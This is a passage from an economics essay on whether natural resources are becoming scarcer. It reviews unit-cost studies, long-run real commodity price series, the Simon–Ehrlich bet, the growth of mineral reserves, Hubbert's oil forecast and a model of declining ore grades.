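Resources for the Future returned to the subject in 1979 with *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, in which Barnett extended the cost figures to 1970. In farming and mining, labour per unit of output was still falling strongly, while combined labour and capital per unit was falling more slowly. Johnson, Bell and Bennett (1980), in *Natural Resource Scarcity*, updated the costs of all four extractive industries and of selected commodities, and saw no case for public action based on scarcity alone. Johnson and Bennett compared the years after 1957 with Barnett and Morse's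 period and also found that scarcity was mostly still decreasing. These studies are not fully independent, because Johnson and Bell had compiled the update to 1970 that Barnett used.

None of this work covered the energy crisis. Hall and Hall (1984), in *Concepts and Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, examined unit costs and relative prices from 1960 to 1980. They fitted a trend to each series, let the slope change in 1969, and allowed a separate jump in 1974 for the oil embargo. Unit costs for coal, oil and gas, and electricity fell through the 1960s, reached their lowest point between 1968 and 1973, and then rose. For coal and electricity, the rise began before the embargo. Coal's unit cost rose by 50% during the 1970s. Farm costs kept falling, though more slowly, while forest products became scarcer by the price measure. The Halls concluded that OPEC and rising scarcity together caused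 the energy crisis, and that OPEC could not have had the same effect without the scarcity.

Barnett disagreed. In *Are Minerals Costing More?* (1981), he and his coauthors, van Muiswinkel and Shechter, blamed the scarcity of oil "mainly or perhaps exclusively" on governments. Middle Eastern oil that cost less than a dollar a barrel to find and produce was selling for about thirty dollars. Of the other minerals they studied, only tin and perhaps bauxite seemed to have become scarcer in the 1970s, and they suspected that governments were the cause there too.

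Both sides may be right, because the Halls measured costs in the United States while Barnett and his colleagues looked at world supply. American oil output outside Alaska had peaked around 1970, and drillers there could have faced poorer prospects while plenty of cheap oil remained under the Persian Gulf. Imports would normally have relieved such a local shortage, but the cartel made them expensive.

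Barnett had also attributed part of the rise in energy costs to environmental and safety laws, and so did not count that part as scarcity. The Halls replied that clean air and water are limited resources too, and that some of these laws made producers pay for using them. They added that coal's unit cost had risen by much more than Barnett's own estimate of pollution-control costs. Their point about the laws also implies that measured costs were too low before the 1970s, and that part of the later increase came from counting costs that had previously been left out.

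Later evidence supports Barnett more on metals than on fuels. The Halls found no general rise in metal costs in the 1970s. *Scarcity and Growth Revisited*, a paper on seven metals from the 1960s to the 1980s, found signs of a changed trend only for silver and iron, and the change for silver did not last. Resources for the Future used the same title for its third volume, published in 2005. In his chapter, Krautkraemer judged that technology had so far eased the scarcity of resource commodities, but that natural services that nobody sells, such as a stable climate, had become scarcer and that technology alone was unlikely to fix this.

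### What unit cost leaves out

Smith (1978), in *Measuring Natural Resource Scarcity*, compared three possible indexes, followed relative prices up to 1973, and concluded that the empirical evidence alone could not show whether resources were becoming scarcer. One reason for doubt is that unit cost measures how hard extraction was last year and takes no account of how much remains or how fast demand is growing. The Halls worked out that unit cost captures the whole sacrifice if digging a ton today has no effect on later costs, but misses the future part if digging it makes later tons harder to reach or brings exhaustion closer.

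The unit cost of harvesting a living resource can fall even as the stock approaches collapse. Suppose better nets and sonar triple the share of a fish stock that a boat can catch in a day, while heavy fishing halves that stock. The boat then catches 50% more fish a day, and the cost per ton falls by a third. So Barnett and Morse's finding that fishing costs had declined is not evidence that fish stocks were safe.

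The Halls and many other economists preferred prices, which can in principle reflect the future. Johnson, Bell and Bennett defended unit cost as the most practical index, with better data than its rivals and enough checks on its theoretical faults. Barnett also rejected scarcity rent as a substitute. He and van Muiswinkel pointed out that when the rich Mesabi ore is gone, its rent disappears too, and the only rents left to measure are the differences between taconite deposits. They conceded that the cost of the most expensive long-term supplier would be a better guide than average cost, but feared that the data problems might be impossible to overcome. Their answer was to use several imperfect measures side by side. Switching to prices would have gained less than its supporters hoped if scarcity rents were as small as most tests of Hotelling's rule suggest.

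Barnett and van Muiswinkel accepted that past cost and price figures had left out relevant pollution costs. But they wanted to count against minerals only the damage done in supplying them, such as oil spills and steel mill smoke, and not car exhaust. They also wanted to count benefits, including the lives saved when strip mines replace underground ones. In the 1979 volume Barnett put the cost of controlling pollution at about 2% of national output and calculated that raising it to 3% by 2000 would take less than 0.1% off annual growth. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that cleaning up would be ruinous, but it doesn't measure the harm from pollution that nobody was paying to control.

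Energy is a harder problem, because machines burning cheap fossil fuel did much of the work once done by labourers. Cleveland, in *Natural Resource Scarcity and Economic Growth Revisited*, re-examined American mining, forestry, fishing and farming with a model based on physical and ecological limits. Krautkraemer reports Cleveland's 1991 finding that farm output per unit of energy fell from 1910 until 1973, so part of the fall in labour and capital costs came from burning more fuel. In the 1920s, for example, about a quarter of American cropland grew feed for draught animals, and replacing them with oil-burning tractors freed that land to feed people.

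In mining, however, output per unit of energy rose from 1919 to the mid-1950s. Miners were using less labour, capital and energy per unit of output, so rising fuel use cannot explain most of the fall that Barnett and Morse measured there. Barnett could add that he meant output to be net of purchased energy and materials, but subtracting fuel at a very low price changes little, and the result still depends on fuel staying cheap. After the mid-1950s, output per unit of energy in mining fell to half its peak. The retests that found mining costs still declining in the 1960s missed this fall because they counted only labour and capital.

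## What real commodity prices have done since 1850

Price records go back further than Barnett and Morse's cost figures and reflect the cost of the fuel and materials that those figures left out. Economists still disagree about the direction of the trend. Cashin and McDermott (2002), in *The Long-Run Behavior of Commodity Prices*, found that the real prices of industrial commodities fell by about 1% a year between 1862 and 1999, a total fall of about three-quarters. Jacks (2024), in *From boom to bust*, found that real commodity prices rose by 41% from 1900 to 2023 and by 47% from 1950 to 2023.

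Both results can be right, because the two studies cover different goods, weight them differently and compare different years. Researchers have to make these choices, and choose a measure of general inflation, before they look for any trend, and their choices can change whether real prices appear to have fallen or risen.

### Building a long price series

The economist David Jacks studied 30 commodities in *From Boom to Bust* (2013). His 2018 revision, on which the 2024 figures build, has yearly prices for 40 commodities up to 2015. He included every commodity with a consistent price series and at least $5 billion of world production in 2011. No single source covers the whole period, so he joined several. For copper, he used Augustus Sauerbeck's Victorian price tables up to 1899, then a dataset that the economists Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang compiled, and United Nations data since 2011.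 His natural gas prices are all American.

To remove inflation, researchers divide each price by a general price index, the deflator. Suppose the price of copper rises tenfold, the price of manufactured goods eightfold, and the price of everything consumers buy, including rents and haircuts, twelvefold. Copper is then 25% more expensive relative to manufactured goods and 17% cheaper relative to what consumers buy. Jacks uses the American consumer price index and reports that other American indexes, including one for manufactured goods, give much the same results.

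Every deflator also has the bias that Vickrey pointed out in the cost figures, because statisticians miss some of the improvement in manufactured goods. The consumer price index may therefore overstate inflation, in which case real commodity prices have risen more than Jacks calculates. If the index overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year, his 47% rise since 1950 would really be about 112%, and a real price that had stayed level would seem to have fallen by 30%.

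Combining the commodities into one index requires weights. If all 40 counted equally, rye, with production worth $5.6 billion in 2011, would matter as much as petroleum, with $3.2 trillion. Weighting by the value of recent production gives too much weight to commodities that have become expensive. Suppose the world spends the same on oil and sugar, and then the price of oil triples and the price of sugar halves while people go on buying the same amounts. The index rises by 75% if weighted by the old spending shares, but by 164% if weighted by the new ones, in which oil counts six times as much as sugar.

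Jacks weighted commodities by their production values in 1975, as a compromise. He could not use a much earlier year because reliable figures for world production begin only in the 1960s and because governments and industry had set some of the most important prices. The US Treasury fixed the dollar price of gold from 1934 to 1972, and the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator, dictated the price of oil from the 1930s until 1973. The 2013 version of his study used 2011 weights and found a rise of 252% since 1900, according to the Mining.com article *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*. That version also covered fewer commodities and ended near the top of a boom, so the weights explain only part of the gap between 252% and 41%.

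### Crops became cheaper, oil and gold did not

A simple comparison of two years can mistake a boom for a trend. Jacks therefore uses a statistical filter to divide the logarithm of each price into three parts:

ln(real price) = long-run trend + medium-run cycle + short-run movement

The trend contains only movements that take more than 70 years, the cycle contains those of 20 to 70 years, and the last part contains everything quicker. Some of his estimates of how far the trend had moved by 2015, in percent:

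| Commodity | Since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | +339 | +152 | +82 |
| Natural gas | +92 | +370 | +79 |
| Coal | +71 | +23 | −4 |
| Gold | +95 | +169 | +104 |
| Chromium | +60 | +173 | +49 |
| Copper | −29 | +7 | 0 |
| Nickel | −50 | +15 | −8 |
| Zinc | −29 | −5 | −4 |
| Iron ore | −24 | −11 | −39 |
| Aluminium | −90 | −57 | −47 |
| Wheat | −81 | −77 | −59 |
| Cotton | −70 | −73 | −63 |
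| Sugar | −82 | −56 | −50 |
| Rubber | −95 | −63 | −44 |

All five grains in the study became cheaper from each of the three starting dates, and so did all eleven "soft" commodities, a group that includes cotton, coffee, sugar and wool. Oil, natural gas, gold and platinum became more expensive from each date. Some of the other metals and minerals rose in price and others fell, and for copper and nickel the direction depends on whether the comparison starts in 1900 or 1950.

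The overall index rose by 23% between 1900 and 2015, and the update puts the rise between 1900 and 2023 at 41%, or about 0.28% a year. *From boom to bust* now also covers soybeans and saw logs, the latter being the product that had become more costly in Barnett and Morse's test. Few of the commodities moved like the overall index, which averages large falls and large rises.

Malthus and Ricardo worried mainly about land, yet its products became much cheaper. The clearest price rises are in fuels, which people burn once and cannot recover. Depletion is one possible cause, but not the only one. Oil and gold had official or managed prices in 1950, so their later rise partly reflects the end of those arrangements and, for oil, the power of OPEC. The price of aluminium, which also comes from the ground, fell by 90%. Without energy, Jacks's index of commodities in the ground has a much flatter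 trend, which peaked in the mid-1970s, fell into the 2000s and had only recently turned up again.

His trend also depends on where the data stop. The filter puts the trend for 2010 about 16% higher when the data end in that year, near the top of a boom, than when they run to 2015, after the boom was over. Later data could also change the present estimate, since the series ends in 2023 and misses the price surge of 2026.

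### Why other economists found a fall

Jacks compared his results with those of Cashin and McDermott, who used *The Economist*'s index of industrial commodities. Only 11 of its 18 commodities are among his 40. The index covers only metals and soft commodities, and leaves out oil, gas, coal and gold. It also weights each commodity by the value of world imports rather than by production. Jacks's data would also show falling prices if limited to crops and metals.

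The index's start and end dates also make the fall steeper. Commodity prices were at a local peak in the mid-1860s, just after the index begins, and near their lowest point in decades in 1999, when it ends. Cashin and McDermott's earlier working paper of the same title (2001) put the fall at 1.3% a year, a figure that other authors still quote. Over 137 years, prices lose five-sixths of their starting value at 1.3% a year and three-quarters at 1%.

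A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows how long the effect of a shock to a commodity price lasts. Economists often write the problem like this:

ln(real price in year t) = a + b × t + u(t), where u(t) = ρ × u(t − 1) + a new shock

Here b is the yearly trend, u is the gap between the price and its trend, and ρ is the share of last year's gap that remains this year. If ρ is less than one, the price gradually returns to its trend after a shock. If ρ equals one, the series has a unit root, meaning that each shock shifts the price permanently.

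How long shocks last greatly affects how precisely a researcher can estimate the trend, b. Suppose new shocks typically move a price by 15% a year, and the researcher has 123 years of data. If each shock disappeared within a year, the standard error of b would be about 0.04 percentage points a year, and a trend of 0.28% a year would be easy to detect. With a unit root, where shocks are permanent, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the researcher could not distinguish a rise of 0.28% a year, or even a fall of 1%, from chance.

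Sudden drops can also look like a gradual trend. Grilli and Yang found that an index of non-fuel commodity prices fell by 0.6% a year between 1900 and 1986. Zanias later extended the index to 1998, allowed for structural breaks (abrupt changes in the level or slope of a trend), and attributed almost all of the fall to two drops, in 1920 and 1984. If Zanias is right, the fall gives no reason to expect prices to keep falling, as a gradual trend would.

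Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2017), in *The Resource Curse, Commodity Prices and Economic Growth*, measured commodity prices relative to those of manufactured goods back to 1650. They combined the prices of 23 commodities, weighted by the exports of Asia, Africa and South America. Their test for a trend works whether or not the series has a unit root. Over the full 361 years, relative commodity prices fell by about 0.9% a year. When they started in 1900, the estimated trend was still negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

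They also found breaks in about 1820, 1872 and 1946:

| Period | Estimated trend per year |
|---|---|
| 1650–1820 | −0.8% |
| 1821–1872 | −0.5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| 1873–1946 | −1.4% |
| 1947–2010 | −1.8% |

The steep fall after 1946 conflicts with Jacks less than it seems to. In the fitted model, prices jump by about 63% in 1946, so the first decades of decline only undo that jump. The index also gives heavy weight to sugar, coffee, tea, cocoa and cotton, which poor countries exported in large quantities and which became much cheaper in Jacks's data too. It leaves out natural gas and gold.

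Sugar also dominates the early part of the index. People in England and Wales consumed twenty times as much of it in 1775 as in 1663, and its price fell as Caribbean supply grew. Sugar was cheap partly because planters did not pay the enslaved people who grew it. Traders shipped almost a million enslaved people to Barbados and Jamaica between 1701 and 1810.

Harvey and colleagues tested the Prebisch–Singer hypothesis, which holds that primary commodities lose value relative to manufactured goods in the long run. One explanation is that many small producers of raw materials compete with one another and pay low wages, while a few large manufacturers can keep their prices up. If so, falling commodity prices partly reflect weak bargaining power rather than plentiful supply. They also estimate that commodity prices fell by 0.43% for each 1% of growth in economic activity. That fits the idea that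 growth makes materials cheaper, but even a centuries-long inverse correlation doesn't establish which caused the other, or whether something else drove both.

Individual commodities show much less of a trend than the index. In an earlier study of 25 price series, several of the same authors reported that eleven had fallen. They later found that they had converted some dollar prices into pounds incorrectly, and corrected the count to five: aluminium, bananas, rice, sugar and tea. Tobacco rose, and the other nineteen had no detectable trend.

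None of these studies allows for the U-shaped price path that Slade's theory predicts. Slade (1982) fitted such curves to metal and fuel prices in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*. Her data ended in the late 1970s, after a decade of sharp increases, so an upturn was easy to find. Prices then fell for most of the next two decades.

Jacks's longer series partly support Slade's curve. By his estimates, the trend price of copper fell by about a third between 1900 and 1950 and has since risen by 7%. The price of nickel fell by more than half and then rose by 15%, and silver fell by 55% and then rose by 67%. But aluminium, bauxite and sulphur became cheaper in both periods, and tin followed the reverse of the curve, rising by half before 1950 and falling by 28% afterwards.

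### Booms that last for decades

Prices can stay above their trend for so long that people living through a boom take it for a permanent change. Jacks's index shows one long cycle from 1903 to 1932 and another from 1965 to 1996. A third began in 1996, peaked in 2010, and was near its lowest point in 2023. Harvey and colleagues found similar cycles, averaging 27 to 31 years, in their older data. Jacks also counts hundreds of shorter booms and busts in individual commodities within these cycles.

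He links the three long cycles to the industrial and urban growth of the United States, then of Europe and Japan after the war, and then of China. Each time, countries building cities and factories wanted far more metal and fuel than existing mines and wells could supply. High prices then led companies to explore, open new mines and improve their methods, until prices fell below the trend. This corrective feedback is slow. Prices rose for 14 years after 1996 and took about as long to come down.

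Three cycles are a small sample, and a filter that picks out swings of 20 to 70 years will find some in almost any series that drifts. Jacks himself warns that "cycle" does not imply regularity, much less predictability, so his chart cannot be used to predict when the next boom will start.

Jacks and Stuermer (2015), in *What drives commodity prices in the long run?*, tried to separate the causes of these swings. For each of 14 commodities between 1850 and 2012, they modelled the growth of world output, the growth of the commodity's production, and its real price. They then sorted unexpected changes into three kinds by their assumed lasting effects. A global demand shock can permanently change both world output and production of the commodity. A supply shock, such as a strike, a war or an unexpected new mine, can permanently change production of the commodity but not world output. The remaining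 shocks are assumed to have no lasting effect on either. They interpret these mainly as changes in the demand for stocks, for example when traders hoard metal because they expect a shortage.

Global demand shocks affected prices for ten years or more and hit different commodities at the same time. Shocks to demand for inventories sometimes affected prices for almost as long. Supply shocks mostly had no clear effect, except on sugar and tin prices, which they affected for up to five years. *What Drives Commodity Price Booms and Busts?* (Jacks and Stuermer, 2017) again found that demand shocks mattered much more than supply shocks, using a slightly different set of 12 commodities from 1870 to 2013.

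When the price of copper doubles, the usual reason is higher demand, not depleted mines. This finding applies only to movements around the trend, because the model gives each commodity a straight trend line that absorbs any steady depletion or improvement in mining. The model also assumes that strong demand leads to new mines and better technology, so its results aren't evidence that this happens. The analysis excludes oil and natural gas, the two fuels with the largest price rises, because those industries had changed too radically.

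### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The most famous test of the price record was a ten-year bet, which lasted less than half as long as one of Jacks's cycles. Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials steadily more expensive. Julian Simon offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials not controlled by governments "will not rise in the long run", and let his opponent choose the materials. Ehrlich and two fellow scientists, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight?*, Simon then reduced the stake to $1,000 because he cared about the principle, not the money.

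Ehrlich's group chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put a notional $200 on each at September 1980 prices. If the basket cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's group would. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski 2022) describes Simon's position as, in economic terms, a short sale of Ehrlich's portfolio. He could win at most $1,000, if the metals became worthless, while his possible loss had no limit.

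All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which implies that the basket's real price fell by 58%. Pooley and Tupy's *Luck or insight?* (2020) puts the fall at 36%, probably because the two figures use different dates. In the yearly averages that Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) uses, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, so the basket fell by roughly a third.

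The bet began in the downward half of the cycle that ended in 1996, which helped Simon regardless of the long-run trend. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) repeated the bet for every possible starting year between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of the 98 ten-year bets and 59% of the 83 bets lasting 25 years, with average gains of 10.5% and 13.8%. The decade that began in 1980 was one of the fifteen worst for him, and the authors concluded that Simon had been lucky.

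These percentages are weaker evidence of growing scarcity than they look. The 98 bets overlap, so a single boom can determine the results of ten of them, and the record contains fewer than eleven separate decades. The terms of the bet also favour Ehrlich when prices have no trend, because a price can rise by more than 100% but cannot fall by more than 100%. Suppose each of the five metals is equally likely to double or halve in price, independently of the others. A doubling earns Ehrlich $200 and a halving costs him $100, so he wins if at least two of the five double, which would happen 81% of the time. Real metal prices move together and usually change by less than this, so the bias is smaller in practice, but it could explain a good part of Ehrlich's 61% success rate.

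Our World in Data avoided this bias by counting each metal in each decade as a separate bet, and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half. An earlier rerun by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, found that Simon would have won five of the century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century.

The winner also depends on which commodities are in the basket. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would have won on all 42 of Jacks's commodities between 1980 and 1990. Crop prices fell for most of the twentieth century, which would have favored Simon in a bet on crops alone, but Ehrlich would usually have won a bet on oil or gold lasting several decades. The two never arranged a second bet. Kirchner recounts that Ehrlich declined a larger one, and that Simon rejected the terms Ehrlich and Stephen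 Schneider proposed in 1995.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, thought both men had chosen the wrong test, because prices reflect the scarcity of resources relative to one another, not their absolute scarcity. This version of Daly's complaint is slightly overstated. If all materials became harder to obtain at once, their prices would rise relative to wages, rents and services, and a consumer price index would show at least part of the change.

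### Far more output at similar prices

The longer record supports Simon better than his own bet did, once output is considered along with price. The world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and about 250 times as much nickel, by Our World in Data's figures. Yet Jacks's trend prices were 29% lower for copper and 50% lower for nickel in 2015 than in 1900. If miners had moved to poorer ore but kept the methods of 1900, that increase in output should have made both metals far more expensive. Schwerhoff and Stuermer's price index of 65 resources has no long-run trend.

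Copper and nickel alone are not enough to support Simon's broader optimism, because other resources have not all followed the same path. Oil costs several times as much in real terms as it did in 1900. Jacks's index as a whole has also risen, though by well under 1% a year, while incomes grew much faster. Economies grew even though some materials became more expensive, and the price record gives no reason to expect every material to become cheaper.

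A flat price also results from several forces at once. Copper might have stayed affordable because prospectors found more of it, because engineers learned to extract it from poorer ore, or because some buyers switched to aluminium. We cannot separate these responses using prices alone, or tell which of them high prices caused.

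## Why reserves grew while they were being used

New supply is the easiest of these responses to count. In 1950 the world had about 100 million tons of copper reserves. Miners produced 339 million tons over the next fifty years, and in 2000 reserves stood at 340 million. Companies must therefore have added 579 million tons in the meantime, almost six times what they started with. Sue Anne Batey Blackman and William Baumol give these figures in an article for Econlib, an online economics library, together with those for four other minerals. The table shows them in millions of tons, with the additions worked out from the other columns:

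| Mineral | Reserves in 1950 | Mined 1950–2000 | Reserves in 2000 | Added 1950–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 100 | 339 | 340 | 579 |
| Iron ore | 19,000 | 37,583 | 140,000 | 158,583 |
| Zinc | 70 | 266 | 190 | 386 |
| Lead | 40 | 150 | 64 | 174 |
| Tin | 6 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Copper reserves have kept growing. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) puts them at about 280 million tons in 1970 and 980 million in 2024, with 712 million tons mined since 1970. Current reserves and the copper mined since then add up to about six times the 1970 reserves. *The Limits to Growth* assumed five times the known reserves in its generous case.

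### What counts as a reserve

Reserves are the known part of a mineral that companies could extract at a profit with present technology and prices. Resources include reserves, known deposits that might become worth mining, and deposits that geologists expect to find. Crustal abundance covers all of the mineral in the earth's crust, including traces such as the copper in ordinary rock.

The three quantities differ enormously. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), the Survey's yearly summary for the metal, lists 980 million tons of reserves but 5 billion tons of resources as of 2015, of which 3.5 billion were undiscovered. Tilton (2019) calculated in *Our mental models of mineral depletion* that, at the rate of mining when he wrote, copper reserves would last about 40 years, resources a little over 300 years, and the copper in the crust 84 million years.

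The fixed-stock fallacy is to treat the first of these numbers as all the copper there will ever be. It is like seeing a week's milk on a shop's shelves and concluding that milk will run out in a week.

Mining companies keep their reserves fairly small because proving ore is expensive. They have to drill closely spaced holes, test the rock, and show that mining it would be profitable. At 10% interest, a profit of 100 in 20 years is worth about 15 today, and the same profit in 50 years is worth less than 1, so few companies will pay to prove ore that they won't mine for half a century. According to *Imperfect Measures*, another chapter of Tilton's 2001 study, companies in many mineral industries have little incentive to add more reserves once they have enough for 20 to 30 years of production.

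This explains why the lifetime of reserves changes so little. *The Limits to Growth* calculated that copper reserves would last 36 years at constant use. Today's reserves would last about 43 years at the present rate of 23 million tons a year. These figures mostly reflect how far ahead companies find it worth planning, and they would be much the same whether the ground held enough copper for 200 years or 1,000.

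### Where the additions came from

Known deposits have often added more to reserves than new discoveries have. Adelman (1994), in *Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves*, reports that American companies added 19 billion barrels to their oil reserves between 1966 and 1977, 17 billion of them in fields discovered before 1966. An extreme case is the Kern River field in California, which was discovered in 1899 and had 54 million barrels of reserves left in 1942. Over the next 44 years it produced 736 million barrels, and it still had 970 million left at the end. The operators had learned the local geology by drilling and had found better ways to extract the oil.

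Copper follows the same pattern. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) tracks every deposit found since 1990 that holds at least half a million tons of copper. The total rose by 37 million tons in the latest yearly review, and more than 60% of the increase came from deposits at existing mining complexes.

Reserves also change with the price of oil, even without new drilling. American oil companies held 39.9 billion barrels of reserves at the end of 2014 and 46.0 billion at the end of 2024, after pumping 40.7 billion in between, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Discoveries and extensions of known fields added 51.0 billion barrels. Revisions removed 16.2 billion, and sales of oil properties added 11.9 billion because buyers recorded more reserves than sellers removed. In 2020, when the pandemic briefly pushed the oil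 price below zero, revisions removed 8.4 billion barrels, twice what the wells produced that year. The oil was still in the ground, and reserves grew by 6.2 billion barrels the next year.

Better technology can increase the reserves of a known oil field. Blackman and Baumol imagine a field that holds 10 million barrels, of which drillers can recover 40%, so its reserves are 4 million. The drillers pump half a million barrels, and then a new technique raises the recoverable share of the rest to 80%. Reserves are now 7.6 million barrels, 90% more than at the start. Technology can also make known oil cheaper to reach. At the Wytch field in England, planners rejected a plan to reach the offshore part from an artificial island because the island would have spoiled a scenic area. Two years later the operator reached the oil by drilling sideways from the shore, for 56% less than the island would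 have cost.

These sources overlap, since a new technique is profitable only above a certain price. Much of the growth is also routine replacement. A company drills the next block of ore because its mine will soon reach it, and would do so even if the price hadn't changed and copper weren't scarce. The 579 million tons are good evidence that the 1950 figure was never a limit, but weaker evidence that the growing scarcity of copper led to its own remedy.

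### Hubbert's forecast and American shale

The best-known forecast based on a fixed stock concerned American oil. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Marion King Hubbert (1956), a geologist at Shell, treated the use of fossil fuels as the exhaustion of "an initially fixed supply". A curve of oil production over time must start and end at zero, and the area under it must equal all the oil that people will ever extract. Knowing that total leaves little freedom in drawing the curve.

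The United States had produced about 52.5 billion barrels by then, and Hubbert expected 150 billion in all, which put the peak at about 1965. He also tried a total of 200 billion. The extra oil equaled eight more East Texas oil fields, but it delayed the peak only to about 1970. *The Limits to Growth* later used the same arithmetic.

American output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and then declined for decades. The peak was somewhat above the 3 billion that Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* gives for the higher of Hubbert's two curves. For a long time, his opponents' estimates had looked much worse than his. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists rival official estimates from the early 1960s that ranged from about 400 billion to 1,000 billion barrels.

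Then companies learned to produce oil from shale and other dense rock by drilling sideways through it and cracking it with fluid under high pressure. US output rose from 1.8 billion barrels in 2008 to 4.5 billion in 2019, well above the 1970 peak (Deming 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels in total, more than Hubbert's higher estimate of what it would ever produce.

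Deming thinks Hubbert's theory was unsound from the beginning, because Hubbert had admitted that a production curve can have several peaks. One of his examples was Illinois, where by about 1910 drillers had found most of the oil they could locate from surface rocks. Output fell for 25 years, until drillers used the seismograph to find new fields, and then rose to a second, much higher peak in 1940. Hubbert nevertheless drew a single peak for the whole country.

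That criticism is fair, but Hubbert's estimate covered only the oil that the methods of his day could extract, and for that oil it was fairly accurate. EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2024* (2026) attributes 27.5 of the 46.0 billion barrels to shale. The remaining 18.5 billion is well below the 30 billion the country had in 1956. He wrongly expected that better methods would only slow the decline.

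Shale revived American oil output after depletion, but output did not pass its 1970 level until 2018. The high prices of the 1970s and early 1980s had not been enough to restore it, and for most of those 48 years the country relied on imports. A country that could not import oil would have had a much harder time.

### The case against a fixed stock

Adelman wanted economists to drop the idea of a fixed stock. He compared it to the luminiferous ether, which physicists once thought carried light and later found they did not need. He argued that an oil industry stops when its costs exceed what buyers will pay, and that the amounts of oil in the ground at the beginning and at the end are "both unknown and unimportant".

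He also pointed out that curves like Hubbert's fit goods that are not mined or drilled for. Production of long-playing records rose from 1948, levelled off, and had nearly ended by 1990 because people had found something better. A rise and fall in output therefore does not prove depletion, since a fall in demand produces the same shape.

Adelman proposed tracking what companies pay to add reserves, instead of the stock. A company that wants more oil can drill in its old fields, explore for new ones, or buy reserves from someone else. If one of these becomes expensive, companies turn to the others and push up their cost too, so growing scarcity should raise the cost of all three. He estimated that an American barrel in the ground sold for $6.94 in 1984 and $4.71 in 1992, and that the cost of developing one fell from $3.84 to $2.87. Neither decline suggests growing scarcity. But Adelman warned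 against concluding much from a comparison of two years, and the price of oil at the well had dropped from $25.88 to $15.99. A fall like that makes reserves less valuable and leads companies to drop their costlier projects, whether or not oil is becoming scarcer.

Tilton, in *On Borrowed Time?*, gives four reasons for rejecting the fixed-stock view. Metals can be recycled, because using them does not destroy them. Other materials and fuels can replace many that become scarce. The quantities in the earth's crust are immense. Most important, rising costs would end demand long before anyone extracted the last ton. He therefore sees depletion as a race between poorer deposits, which raise costs, and new technology, which lowers them. Technology has mostly been ahead for a century, but Tilton thinks nobody can know whether it will stay there. Even Adelman, who was more confident, wrote that mankind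 "has won big--so far".

### Poorer rock, more metal

*Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2015) combines geology and economics to offer an explanation of why technology kept pace so closely that many prices stayed roughly level. It starts from geochemists' observation that the earth's crust contains far more metal in low-grade rock than in high-grade rock.

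Suppose miners can work copper ore down to a grade of 4%, meaning that a ton of rock contains 40 kilograms of copper. One invention lets them work ore down to 2%, the next to 1%, and the next to 0.5%. Each invention lowers the grade by less than the one before, so the returns to invention are diminishing. But poor rock is so plentiful that each step opens up the same amount of copper, say 100 million tons. If every invention costs the same, the cost of technology per new ton of copper stays constant.

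In the model, the quantity of metal at grade O is δ/O, where O is a fraction between 0 and 1 and δ is larger for more abundant metals. The total above the lowest workable grade is therefore

S = δ × ln(1/O)

Technology lowers that grade along the path O = e^(−μN), where N is the level of technology and μ is the strength of its effect. Substituting the second equation into the first cancels the logarithm against the exponential:

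S = δ × μ × N

Reserves thus grow in proportion to technology. The price that follows is

p = (1/η + ψ) / (δ × μ)

Here 1/η is the research cost of one invention and ψ is the cost of building the machine that uses it. Nothing in this formula changes over time, so each metal's price stays flat however much people use, though abundant metals are cheaper than rare ones.

Schwerhoff and Stuermer collected data on 65 resources from 1700 to 2018. Yearly extraction grew more than 6,000-fold, from 3.3 million tons to 21 billion, while world output of all goods and services grew about 190-fold. Their price index stayed flat, which fits the model, but it weights all the resources equally. Fossil fuels make up about two-thirds of the tonnage, and some of them have become more expensive. Copper grades also fit the model. The average grade has fallen from about 20% five thousand years ago to less than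 1%, and the fall has slowed in percentage points.

The exact balance comes from the equations Schwerhoff and Stuermer chose, and they acknowledge that other equations would give other results. If poorer rock held less metal than they assume, or if inventions lowered the minable grade by less, the price would rise and economic growth would slow. In their model, the supply of metal also grows without limit as the grade approaches zero.

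Growing demand is also a problem for the argument. Suppose that each halving of the ore grade makes another billion tons of copper available, and that use grows by 2% a year from 23 million tons. The first billion lasts 31 years, the second 19 and the third 14. Inventors would have to make ore of half the previous grade usable at ever shorter intervals, and the economy would have to spend more on their research every year. In the model it can afford to, because research spending grows with output.

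In this account, firms develop new technology because customers want more metal. The price never moves, so it gives no warning of scarcity. If mining has worked this way, supply expanded ahead of scarcity, and the corrective feedback seldom had to start.

### Harder rock and slower mines

A ton of copper takes 100 tons of ore at a grade of 1%, and 200 tons at 0.5%. Miners have to crush and grind all of that rock, then mix it with water to float off the grains that contain copper. Unless methods improve, each halving of the grade roughly doubles the energy and water needed for a ton of metal. Cheap energy has made this easier to afford, and Cleveland found that American mines produced less per unit of energy after the mid-1950s. Flanagan lists declining grades among the reasons American copper output fell in 2025.

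Poorer ore alone does not make copper scarcer in the economic sense. Copper's flat price suggests that savings elsewhere have so far covered the cost of the extra energy and water that poorer ore requires.

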